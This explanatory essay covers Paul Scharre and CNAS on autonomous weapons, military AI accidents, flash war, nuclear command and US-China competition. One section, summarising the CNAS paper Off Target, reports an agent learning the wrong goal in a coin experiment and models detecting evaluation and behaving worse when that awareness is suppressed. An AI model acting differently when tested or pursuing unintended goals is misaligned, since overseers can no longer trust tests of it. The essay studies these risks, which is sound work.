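# Paul Scharre and CNAS on military AI, strategic stability and advanced AI risk

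## Who Paul Scharre and CNAS are, and how they approach AI

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst and former US Army Ranger who writes about artificial intelligence and war. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington. He wrote *Army of None* (2018), about autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), about AI and the balance of power between states. Before joining CNAS, he worked at the Pentagon, where he led the group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons.

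Scharre traces his interest to Iraq. In 2007 his Ranger unit came across a roadside bomb, and he expected a technician in a heavy protective suit to defuse it. The disposal team sent a small robot instead. "And the light bulb went on in my head," he told TIME. He told the Carnegie Council that he had read the futurist Ray Kurzweil in the late 1990s and found the predictions "wild-eyed and crazy". The wars made some of them seem less so. The US military sent thousands of robots to Iraq and Afghanistan for bomb disposal and surveillance, and Scharre doubts that anyone had planned it. When he later became a civilian analyst at the Pentagon, officials were drawing up plans for robots on land, at sea and in the air. They expected the robots to become more autonomous, but had not settled how much autonomy they would accept in armed ones.

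### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon answered in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon is one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model.

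So a missile that homes in on a ship its operator chose is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. The Israeli Harpy drone is autonomous because it finds its own target. As Scharre explained in a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, its operators launch it towards an area where they think there may be enemy radars. It can search over hundreds of kilometres, circle for up to two and a half hours, and attack a radar whose position nobody knew at launch.

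Under the directive, designers must build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for development, and its head of acquisition for fielding.

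The exemptions are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do supervised defensive systems that fire at equipment rather than people, such as the guns and missiles that protect ships from attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

US policy also does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each action before the machine takes it. News reports often get this wrong, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which states that the policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. In a separate note on the policy, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself.

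Scharre's (2023) line-by-line review of the revised text in *NOTEWORTHY* found that the Pentagon had tightened some rules and loosened others. It added a geographic limit to the existing time limit, which in his reading rules out weapons that roam without bounds, and made clear that a substantially modified weapon needs a fresh review. Among the looser rules, testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, rather than "ensure" it as in the 2012 text, and a supervised defensive weapon no longer has to be near people who could physically shut it down. The phrase about human judgment did not change. Scharre thought changing it would have been very significant because US diplomats rely on it so heavily at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) saw keeping it as a missed chance to clear up an ambiguity.

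These rules come from the 2023 text, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update in a memorandum of 5 June 2026. The memorandum allowed 90 days for the update and called for annual reviews afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine veteran, objected to the pace and asked the defense secretary how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding or shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). In late July, with the update still pending, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them. Congress was also drafting its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a detailed Senate bill with an uncertain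 path to passage and a House version that left more to the Pentagon.

### The two books

*Army of None* grew out of the problem that the directive had addressed. Scharre asks what happens when a military drone has as much autonomy as a self-driving car and can find and attack the enemy without asking permission. He expects armed forces to keep moving in that direction, because robots can take risks that commanders would not ask of soldiers, and because a machine that can decide for itself keeps working after the enemy jams its radio link. He does not think such weapons are illegal in themselves. In his 2018 talk, he pointed out that the laws of war govern effects on the battlefield and do not require a human to choose each target. He argues for human control because machines can fail and may lack moral judgment. Klare's (2018) review, also titled *Army of None*, retells the book's best-known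 story. On a ridge in Afghanistan, Scharre's team watched a girl of five or six herding goats and talking on a radio, evidently scouting their position for the Taliban. By Scharre's account, the laws of war allowed them to shoot her, but none of the soldiers suggested it. Scharre doubts that a machine could distinguish between what was legal and what was right, and he concludes that people should stay in charge of the critical decisions as a "fail-safe".

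In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre turns from weapons to national power. He told the Carnegie Council that coal and steel output became measures of a country's strength during the Industrial Revolution, and that states were later willing to fight over oil. He argues that the equivalents for AI are data, computing hardware, human talent and institutions, meaning the organisations that turn the other three into something useful. In his view, whoever leads in these will be best placed in a world that runs on AI. He also warns that the United States "could cede military dominance" to China if it moves too slowly.

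Scharre argues for restraint in one book and for speed in another, and there is some tension between the two positions. He told TIME that his worry about accidents with powerful AI is a minority view in national security, where people tend "to prioritize staying ahead of competitors".

### CNAS and its funders

Scharre left the Pentagon for CNAS in 2013. The centre presents itself as bipartisan, although InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* calls it progressive and notes that former Democratic officials lead it. CNAS does not let its staff present their opinions as the institution's, which is a good reason to distinguish Scharre's views from his colleagues'.

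Most of the centre's work on AI risk now belongs to one project, which CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* divides into five lines of effort:

- the dangers of advanced AI, among them cyberattacks, biological weapons, threats to nuclear stability and loss of control;
- control over computing power as a means of governing AI;
- the safety of US military AI;
- Chinese decision-making about AI and stability;
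- economic tools, such as those that shape how AI spreads abroad.

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, pays for the project. It has for years been one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures is also the biggest donor to CNAS in the tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, with two grants in 2023 and 2024 totaling about $3.5 million. CNAS's operating budget was around $13.8 million in 2024, according to Impala's *Center for a New American Security Inc*. At that rate, the two grants equal roughly an eighth of two years' spending.

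Defence money is of a similar order. The Quincy Institute (2025), a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, counted $6.6 million from Pentagon contractors to CNAS between 2019 and 2023. Only the Atlantic Council took more. The donor list for fiscal 2020 in InfluenceWatch shows at least $500,000 from the arms maker Northrop Grumman and between $250,000 and $500,000 from Neal Blue, who heads General Atomics, the company behind the Predator drone. The State Department gave at least $500,000 as well, and another donor was the Pentagon's own policy office, which oversees reviews under Directive 3000.09. (Relations have since cooled. In 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would limit its ties with CNAS and several other think tanks, and barred service members from certain fellowships there.)

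CNAS takes money both from companies that stand to sell autonomous weapons and from a philanthropy concerned about AI catastrophe. Readers of its reports should know about both, though none of this proves that a donor shaped a finding.

### How a defence analyst reasons about AI

In writing about AI disasters, a catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover, such as an epidemic that killed millions, started by someone who had used AI to design the pathogen. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. If AI systems took power away from people for good, that would qualify even if nobody died. CNAS does not sort its list of dangers this way, and a defence planner has little need to, since governments want to prevent both. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who gives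 great weight to future generations, because extinction would also mean that those generations never live.

Defence analysts use the term strategic stability for a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Klare's review gives an example of how AI could upset it. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines and mobile launchers because an enemy cannot find them all, so some would survive a surprise attack. If AI-guided drones could track them, a government in a crisis might launch its missiles for fear of losing them, and its rival, expecting this, might fire even earlier. Even unreliable drones could have this effect if leaders feared that they worked.

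That example doesn't depend on a machine that is more intelligent than people or has aims of its own. Scharre typically argues this way, starting from what has already gone wrong, how large organisations behave, and what rivals do to one another.

Scharre told TIME that accidents with weaponised AI "will happen" because countries are already putting AI into their armed forces. The directive defines failure at length, listing causes familiar to anyone who has worked with weapons, including human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

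Scharre's reasoning about institutions can make the danger look smaller. He found estimates that the US military spends about 1 per cent of its money on AI and told the Carnegie Council, "That is not an arms race," although officials and AI researchers often call it one. He attributes the low spending partly to inertia, since most of a defence budget resembles the previous year's, and partly to the Pentagon's weak position as a buyer. It controlled 36 per cent of the world's research and development spending in 1960 and controls about 3 per cent now, so it has to get AI from private companies, which it does badly. Scharre also asked why weapons that hunt for targets by themselves had not spread. The US Navy had an anti-ship missile in the 1980s that could search for Soviet ships over the horizon by itself, but retired it in the 1990s. One reason people familiar with the missile gave him was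 that a ship carries only a few expensive missiles, so a captain who does not know where the enemy is has little reason to fire one.

In *Army of None*, Scharre observed that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seemed to be "the assumption that others might do so", and he warned that this assumption could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A typical existential-risk argument starts instead from the properties of a system that does not exist yet. Its author supposes an AI that is better than people at planning, research and persuasion, and whose goals differ from those its makers intended, then infers that it would have reason to resist correction. Past weapons accidents are of limited help in judging this argument, because no past weapon had those properties. An analyst who relies on precedent may therefore be slow to see dangers without precedent. Scharre does not rule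 such dangers out. "There might be systems that are simply too dangerous to build or deploy," he told TIME, adding that nobody yet knows.

Scharre and his CNAS colleagues describe three ways AI could lead to disaster. The first is in war, where AI could cause accidents or escalate a conflict. The extreme case is what Scharre calls a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate the fighting faster than people can stop it. The second is through competition, above all between the United States and China, if rivals cut testing and safeguards because each fears being overtaken. The third is loss of control, when people can no longer correct, constrain or stop an AI system. These dangers can also combine. For example, a government that fears its rival may field a weapon before testing it properly, and the weapon may then fail during a crisis.

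## How military AI could cause accidents and unintended escalation

Scharre made his main case about accidents in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which CNAS published in 2016, and developed it in *Army of None*. He worries about how long a malfunction in an autonomous weapon can last. A person who picks each target may notice the problem after the first bad shot and stop, but a weapon that picks its own targets may keep attacking the wrong ones until it runs out of ammunition or somebody regains control. So Scharre asks how much damage a weapon could do in that time, as well as how often it fails.

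### Normal accidents

Scharre takes his theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems will eventually fail even when competent people run them well, and called these failures normal accidents. Such systems are complex, meaning their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means each step sets off the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Operators of a complex system can usually work out what is going wrong before it does much harm if the system is slow, but in a fast one they find out afterwards.

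Engineers can test a self-driving car on the roads it will use, but they cannot test a weapon against tactics the enemy is keeping secret. The enemy will also look for inputs that confuse the weapon.

Weapons that run the same software have the same flaws, whereas soldiers make different mistakes at different times. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) describes how a timing error in a Patriot air defence battery's software let an Iraqi Scud missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's clock had drifted by about a third of a second over 100 hours of continuous running. The clock in any other battery with that software would have drifted too if the crew had left it on as long.

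Identical machines can share a flaw that makes them all fail at once. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 human crews each have an independent 1 per cent chance of firing on a friendly aircraft in a given battle. On average ten will do so, and the chance that all of them will is effectively zero. If 1,000 identical machines replace the crews, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the battle triggers a flaw they share, the average falls to one mistaken attack per battle. But that average comes from 999 battles with no mistakes and one in which every machine fires on its own side, an outcome Scharre calls mass fratricide.

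The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose views Scharre discusses at length in *Army of None*, thinks machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't panic or take revenge and can hold their fire at risk to themselves. He may be right about their average behavior, but Scharre could also be right about the risk of rare disasters, which a low average rate of violations can hide.

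### Patriot and Aegis

The Patriot later failed in the opposite way, firing when it should not have. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to base. The computer had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery had no link to the wider network that might have exposed the error. Its crew had very little time to decide whether to trust the classification.

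The second case, on 2 April, is closer to a normal accident. By Scharre's account in *Army of None*, batteries were by then keeping their launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire until a person acted. This safeguard worked only as long as everyone remembered which mode the system was in. When a false track of an incoming ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without an order to fire, and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

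John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns, blamed uncritical trust in automation. Patriot crews nominally supervised the machine but had not learned when to doubt it. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With nearly everything in the sky friendly, even a tiny error rate will kill friendly aircrews.

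Scharre contrasts the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system, which does a similar job for warships. Aegis crews decide in advance which threats the computer may engage and under what conditions, and they practise choosing between modes. They reserve the fully automatic mode for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and they can stop the system from firing with a physical switch. In Scharre's view, the captain and crew remain responsible for what the automation does, whereas the Patriot crews had in practice handed the decision to the automation.

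Better training and organisation clearly help, but the Aegis record does not show that they can prevent such accidents. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the crew, under stress, believed it was descending to attack, which lends some support to Arkin's argument. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. Navy investigators faulted the captain's decision to fire. Aegis ships have also spent most of their service at peace, so a clean record in automatic mode is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a crowded wartime sky.

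Scharre acknowledges that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. The US Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the safety programme it set up after the *Thresher* sank in 1963. But sea pressure is the same in war as in peace, and crews can practise handling it every day, which they cannot do with an enemy's real tactics.

### Flash war

The accidents so far have involved failures in only one side's machines. In a flash war, both sides' machines would work as intended, but their interaction would cause a disaster.

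Accidents and unintended escalation could begin with pressure for speed. Scharre often quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked what the United States should do if its rivals hand decisions to machines that act faster than people but have worse judgement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation concerned with global risks, Scharre noted that ships have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s because crews cannot react to several incoming missiles at once. He expects mach -run combat to spread from this small area until, several decades from now, swarms of drones fight along whole fronts while commanders adjust the general plan. Chinese military scholars call the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to direct a "battlefield singularity".

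The next step is interaction. Each side can test its own weapons but not how they will behave when they meet the other side's, because both keep their software secret. An accident on Amazon shows what can follow. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook. One seller's program kept setting its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other program set its price at 1.270589 times the first, perhaps because that seller did not own a copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.2684. After *n* rounds from a starting price *P*₀, the price is:

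*P*ₙ = *P*₀ × (0.9983 × 1.270589)ⁿ ≈ *P*₀ × 1.2684ⁿ

If the book had started at $100, its price would have passed $1,000 after ten rounds and $125,000 after 30. It would have reached the actual peak of about $23.7 million after roughly 52 rounds (ln(237,000) ÷ ln(1.2684)). The sellers' programs ran about one round a day, so this would have taken less than two months. At one round per millisecond, it would have taken about a twentieth of a second.

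Neither seller could have found the problem by checking one program, because it depended on the product of the two programs' multipliers. Prices fall if that product is below one and rise until someone intervenes if it is above one. In a military version, each side's weapons might respond to any attack with slightly more force than they received, which a planner could defend as deterrence.

People escalate too, but Scharre thinks they handle vague instructions better than autonomous systems do. A commander can tell a ship's captain to defend the ship without starting a war and trust the captain to work out what that means. He told 80,000 Hours that adding autonomy to something like the Cuban Missile Crisis would make it more brittle.

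Something similar happened in stock markets during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped to drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points before it recovered most of the loss within the hour. A five-second pause in one futures market helped prices start to recover. Regulators later extended circuit breakers, which suspend trading when prices move too sharply.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading, but "there's no good way to do that in warfare," Scharre said. A circuit breaker needs an authority that both sides obey, and two countries at war have none. Traders lose little when everyone has to pause, but a country that stops shooting alone may lose its forces. Exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades of the May 2010 flash crash, whereas a missile strike can't be undone. Each country can still limit its own weapons, as Directive 3000.09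 does with time and area limits, but it will be tempted to loosen those limits if it thinks the enemy has none.

No flash war has ever happened, and the evidence that one could is mostly analogy. Physical distance also limits how fast most fighting can go. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a missile exchange would unfold over hours and even a rapid ground invasion over days or weeks. He makes an exception for cyberspace, where attacks can take down infrastructure in seconds and where he expects people to cede control to machines much sooner. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, or as a burst of automated fire that starts a war people then have to fight and end at human speed.

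### Nuclear command

Planners of nuclear forces face what they call the always/never dilemma: the weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. These goals can conflict, because a safeguard against an unauthorised launch may also obstruct an authorised one. Although errors are far more serious with nuclear weapons, Scharre thinks well-designed automation could help meet both goals. It could make communications more reliable, help analysts track mobile missile launchers, and give leaders better information and more than the few minutes they may now have when an alarm sounds.

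Scharre's case for caution starts with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty one night in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. They would have struck within perhaps 20 minutes, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Petrov knew that new Soviet technology often failed, and he could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

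Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that this describes older, rule-based software. She suggested that a modern language model might reason much as Petrov did, because its training data includes writing about deterrence, false alarms and the stakes of nuclear war, and its developers can train it to be cautious.

"They might, maybe," Scharre replied. "But how reliably would be the question." Nobody has training data for a surprise nuclear attack, and AI systems often do badly in situations unlike those in their training. Nor can anyone test a warning system in real conditions, as engineers test a car. If the system gives a 70 per cent chance of an attack, its explanation may not reflect how it reached that figure. He also cited VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s that was supposed to predict a US attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. The KGB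 rewarded agents for sending in reports, so they filled VRYAN with worthless ones.

These are good reasons to distrust the machine, but most of them also apply to people. No officer has trained on a real surprise attack either, and by his own account Petrov was close to guessing. A different officer might have passed the warning on. Scharre's answer does not show that people are more reliable. Part of his case is instead that people understand the moral stakes.

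Simulations give some support to his caution. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) cites a King's College London study of simulated crises in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. The article argues, however, that fear of an AI launching nuclear missiles distracts from more realistic dangers. A model's play in a war game is also weak evidence of what it would advise in a real command post.

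Scharre's most useful suggestion is to give AI a narrower job. When an alarm sounds, officers could ask a system to make the best case that the alarm is false, for example because someone loaded a training tape or another country launched a research rocket. Its designers would deliberately bias it towards doubt, and people would still decide. This would use the model's breadth of knowledge without relying on its estimate of the odds. However, a persuasive case for doubt could also delay the response to a real attack, which would weaken the "always" side of the dilemma.

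Even if AI played no part in launch decisions, it could destabilize a crisis if a government feared that AI-assisted surveillance had exposed its hidden missiles. Scharre thinks it very unlikely that one country could destroy all of another's nuclear weapons by finding them with AI, but he suspects that such fears explain part of China's nuclear build-up. If he could choose one binding rule, all nuclear powers would agree to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. US and Chinese leaders have already endorsed that principle.

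### From drones to chatbots

Much of the military AI now in use is software that reads, summarises and recommends. *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, April 2026; excerpted on the CNAS site) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and plan strikes. The article predicts that AI agents, which act as well as advise, will come next.

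The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, but *Off Target* notes that the strategy does not define the word.

That paper, by Caleb Withers and two co-authors, is the fullest CNAS treatment of what imperfect alignment could mean in war. Scharre commented on a draft but did not write the paper. Withers and the co-authors support the Pentagon's sense of urgency. They argue that misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability and that more capability will not fix it. Improvements will make a targeting system that often misses more accurate, but they will also make one that has learned to pursue the wrong targets better at hitting them.

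Tests may not reveal that an AI system has learned the wrong goal. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. It had learned to run to that end, which had always led it to the coin during training. A military system might similarly learn to win engagements without regard to escalation, and nobody would know until a crisis in which winning an engagement risked escalation.

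Newer models are also harder to test because they can often detect when they are being tested. On some alignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be under evaluation more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features associated with that awareness, the model behaved worse. This finding weakens the Pentagon's traditional response to accidents, which is to do more testing.

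*Off Target* also suggests that misalignment may be more likely in military use, because war produces novel situations and because training models to be honest and harmless prepares them poorly for deception and force. This is plausible but still a conjecture. The paper acknowledges that researchers have barely studied it and that models have so far behaved worse in contrived experiments than in deployment. It recommends exercises that assume a model is working against its operators, to test whether the safeguards would catch it. It also recommends that agencies with sensitive uses buy from at least two independent developers, so that a flaw in one model does not affect all their systems.

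In July 2025, the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Klare 2026, *AI Goes to War*). Early in 2026 it fell out with Anthropic, which refused to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own agreement soon afterwards, according to an article on the peace-studies site Transcend. *Off Target* attributes the dispute partly to disagreement over how to handle unreliable or misaligned models in war. US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so a supplier's terms can be stricter than the government's own rules. But those terms bind only that supplier, and the Pentagon was able to go to a competitor.

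### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, reported that AI had nearly led the US military into a confrontation with China that spring, during the Iran war. An intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

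*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest secondary account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials re-examined the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

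CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". It could not establish what the ship was carrying. Nor could it establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, as Feng (2026) noted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The Pentagon did not comment to CNN, and Central Command, which runs US forces in the region, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, and two weeks later Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described it as not independently verified.

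If the account is right, the near miss was serious, but the claims about it went too far. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, wrote that it could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to lead to fighting, and the fighting to a nuclear war. A similar dispute in 1993, which didn't involve AI, left China furious but did not lead to war. The United States had insisted that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and pressed for an inspection, which found none.

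This incident looks like the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado, in that a machine misclassified something and the people nominally in charge believed it. It was not a flash war, because China had no automated system in the exchange and events moved at human speed, which gave people time to stop them. The report's familiar format made the error harder to see, because readers could not tell that a chatbot had done the analysis. According to Schuler, the military has no single standard for checking what AI produces.

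Scharre had foreseen this kind of weakness. He told 80,000 Hours that AI would probably synthesise intelligence reports for commanders within 15 to 20 years, and warned of "weird vulnerabilities" when it did. That happened sooner than he expected, as the US military was already using AI to synthesise intelligence in the Iran war.

### Would a ban help?

Campaigners for a treaty can accept nearly all of Scharre's account of accidents and still think his remedies are too weak. They argue that if complex weapons will sometimes fail however well people run them, governments should not build the dangerous ones and then rely on training. Human Rights Watch wants new international law that prohibits weapons that operate without meaningful human control. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting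 the rest.

Scharre doubts that a broad ban on autonomous weapons would hold. A permitted weapon may differ from a forbidden one by a few lines of software that no inspector can see, and countries that expect others to cheat will be reluctant to give up a useful weapon. He thinks narrower rules, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, are more achievable. The campaigners' best reply is that a rule can change what armed forces buy and train for even if some countries break it. Scharre makes a similar point about nuclear command, where he argues that the United States should keep humans in control whatever its rivals do.

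A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the chatbot in the Chinese ship case, because it was not a weapon and people made every decision to act on its report. Preventing that error would have taken a rule about intelligence work, such as a requirement to label AI analysis and check it against the original sources before anyone sends out aircraft.

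## How US-China competition could weaken AI safety

Scharre's second route to disaster is that armed forces might field weapons they can't trust, despite having good reason not to, because they fear a rival will deploy first.

### The four battlegrounds

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile. A technology like electricity makes a country richer, and the wealth then pays for military power. He cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Scharre expects AI to reward early adopters too. The four battlegrounds in his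 2023 book are the things he thinks early adopters will need.

The first is data. Scharre doubts that China's huge population and weak privacy protections give it the advantage people often assume. His reasons are that American platforms collect data from users all over the world, and that data gathered for one purpose, such as shopping records, often don't help with another, such as finding submarines.

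Computing power is the clearest American strength. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, or the machines that produce them, and nearly all are in the United States or in friendly places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, puts the American share of the world's computing power at 74.4 per cent.

China educates many of the best AI researchers, but a large number move to the United States and stay, so the American supply of AI talent depends heavily on immigration policy. Institutions are the hardest of the four to measure. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies had learned to use it better.

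Export controls have become so prominent in the US-China rivalry partly because a government can block chip sales to a rival but can do little to damage the rival's institutions.

### From a rival's progress to an accident

A rival's software is harder to assess than its ships, which satellites can count. Planners who don't know how good that software is may assume the worst and field their own system sooner. Testing is an obvious place to save time because it comes late in development. But AI needs more testing than most technologies, and in 2019 the RAND Corporation found the Pentagon's procedures "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". An accident with an undertested system could hurt the country that fielded it, or hit the rival and start a fight that neither wanted.

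Scharre's best evidence that pressure shortens testing comes from the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state but carried out only 33 under schedule pressure. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager blamed the rush to meet a funding deadline.

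No foreign rival set that deadline, however. The Osprey shows that armed forces cut tests under pressure, but Scharre has to infer that a rival's progress would have the same effect. His 2021 article gives no example of a country skipping tests of a military AI system because of another country's actions. He answers the objection that military bureaucracy is too slow to race by pointing to the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment but still went into production before its first test flight.

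### The choice between testing and deploying

A simple formal game, which Scharre does not use himself, shows what his argument requires. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to test a new system fully or deploy it early. Let *g* be a country's gain from deploying while the other is still testing, and *L* the loss to the country that falls behind. Let *a* be the harm a country expects from accidents with its own undertested system, and *e* the harm it expects from accidents with the other's. If both test, each scores zero. The table uses invented values of *g* = 2, *L* = 10, *a* = 4 and *e* = 3.

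| | China tests fully | China deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **US tests fully** | US 0, China 0 | US −13, China −2 |
| **US deploys early** | US −2, China −13 | US −7, China −7 |

If China tests, the United States does best to test too, because 0 is better than −2. If China deploys early, the United States does best to follow, because −7 is better than −13. China faces the same choice. If American leaders think that China will deploy early with probability *p*, they will do so themselves when:

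*p* > (*a* − *g*) ÷ (*L* − *g*) = (4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 25%

So two governments that would both prefer to test can end up at −7 each, just because each sees a one-in-three chance that the other won't test.

For this race to the bottom on safety to occur, each side must believe that falling behind would be worse for it than accidents with its own system (*L* > *a*), and that the other side is likely enough to deploy early. The second belief is unnecessary if leaders think a head start is worth more than the accidents it risks (*g* > *a*), because they will then deploy early whatever the rival does. Nobody knows the value of *a* for a new technology, and Scharre warns that organisations under pressure misperceive risk, as some sociologists think NASA did before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. In the numerical example, leaders who put *a* at 1 instead of 4 would always deploy early.

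The condition does not include *e*, the harm from the rival's accidents, because a country suffers that harm whether or not it tests its own system. The risk that accidents could hurt both sides therefore does not by itself make either more careful.

There are signs of both beliefs. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy comes close to stating the first, ranking the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment. As for the second, American analysts often doubt China's safety standards, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint in September 2026 that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

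An unreliable weapon may bring little or no advantage, or even be a disadvantage, and commanders want weapons that do what they expect. Scharre acknowledges these incentives and thinks governments can strengthen them. He considers the race dangerous but not inevitable.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre bases his objection to the phrase "AI arms race" on the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race involves abnormally fast growth in military spending by rival states. Normal growth is 4 to 5 per cent a year, and in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. That figure measures the level of spending, not its growth, but it still supports his argument, because AI spending would have had to rise about eightfold in a single year,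 by about $35 billion, to lift the budget's growth from 5 to 10 per cent.

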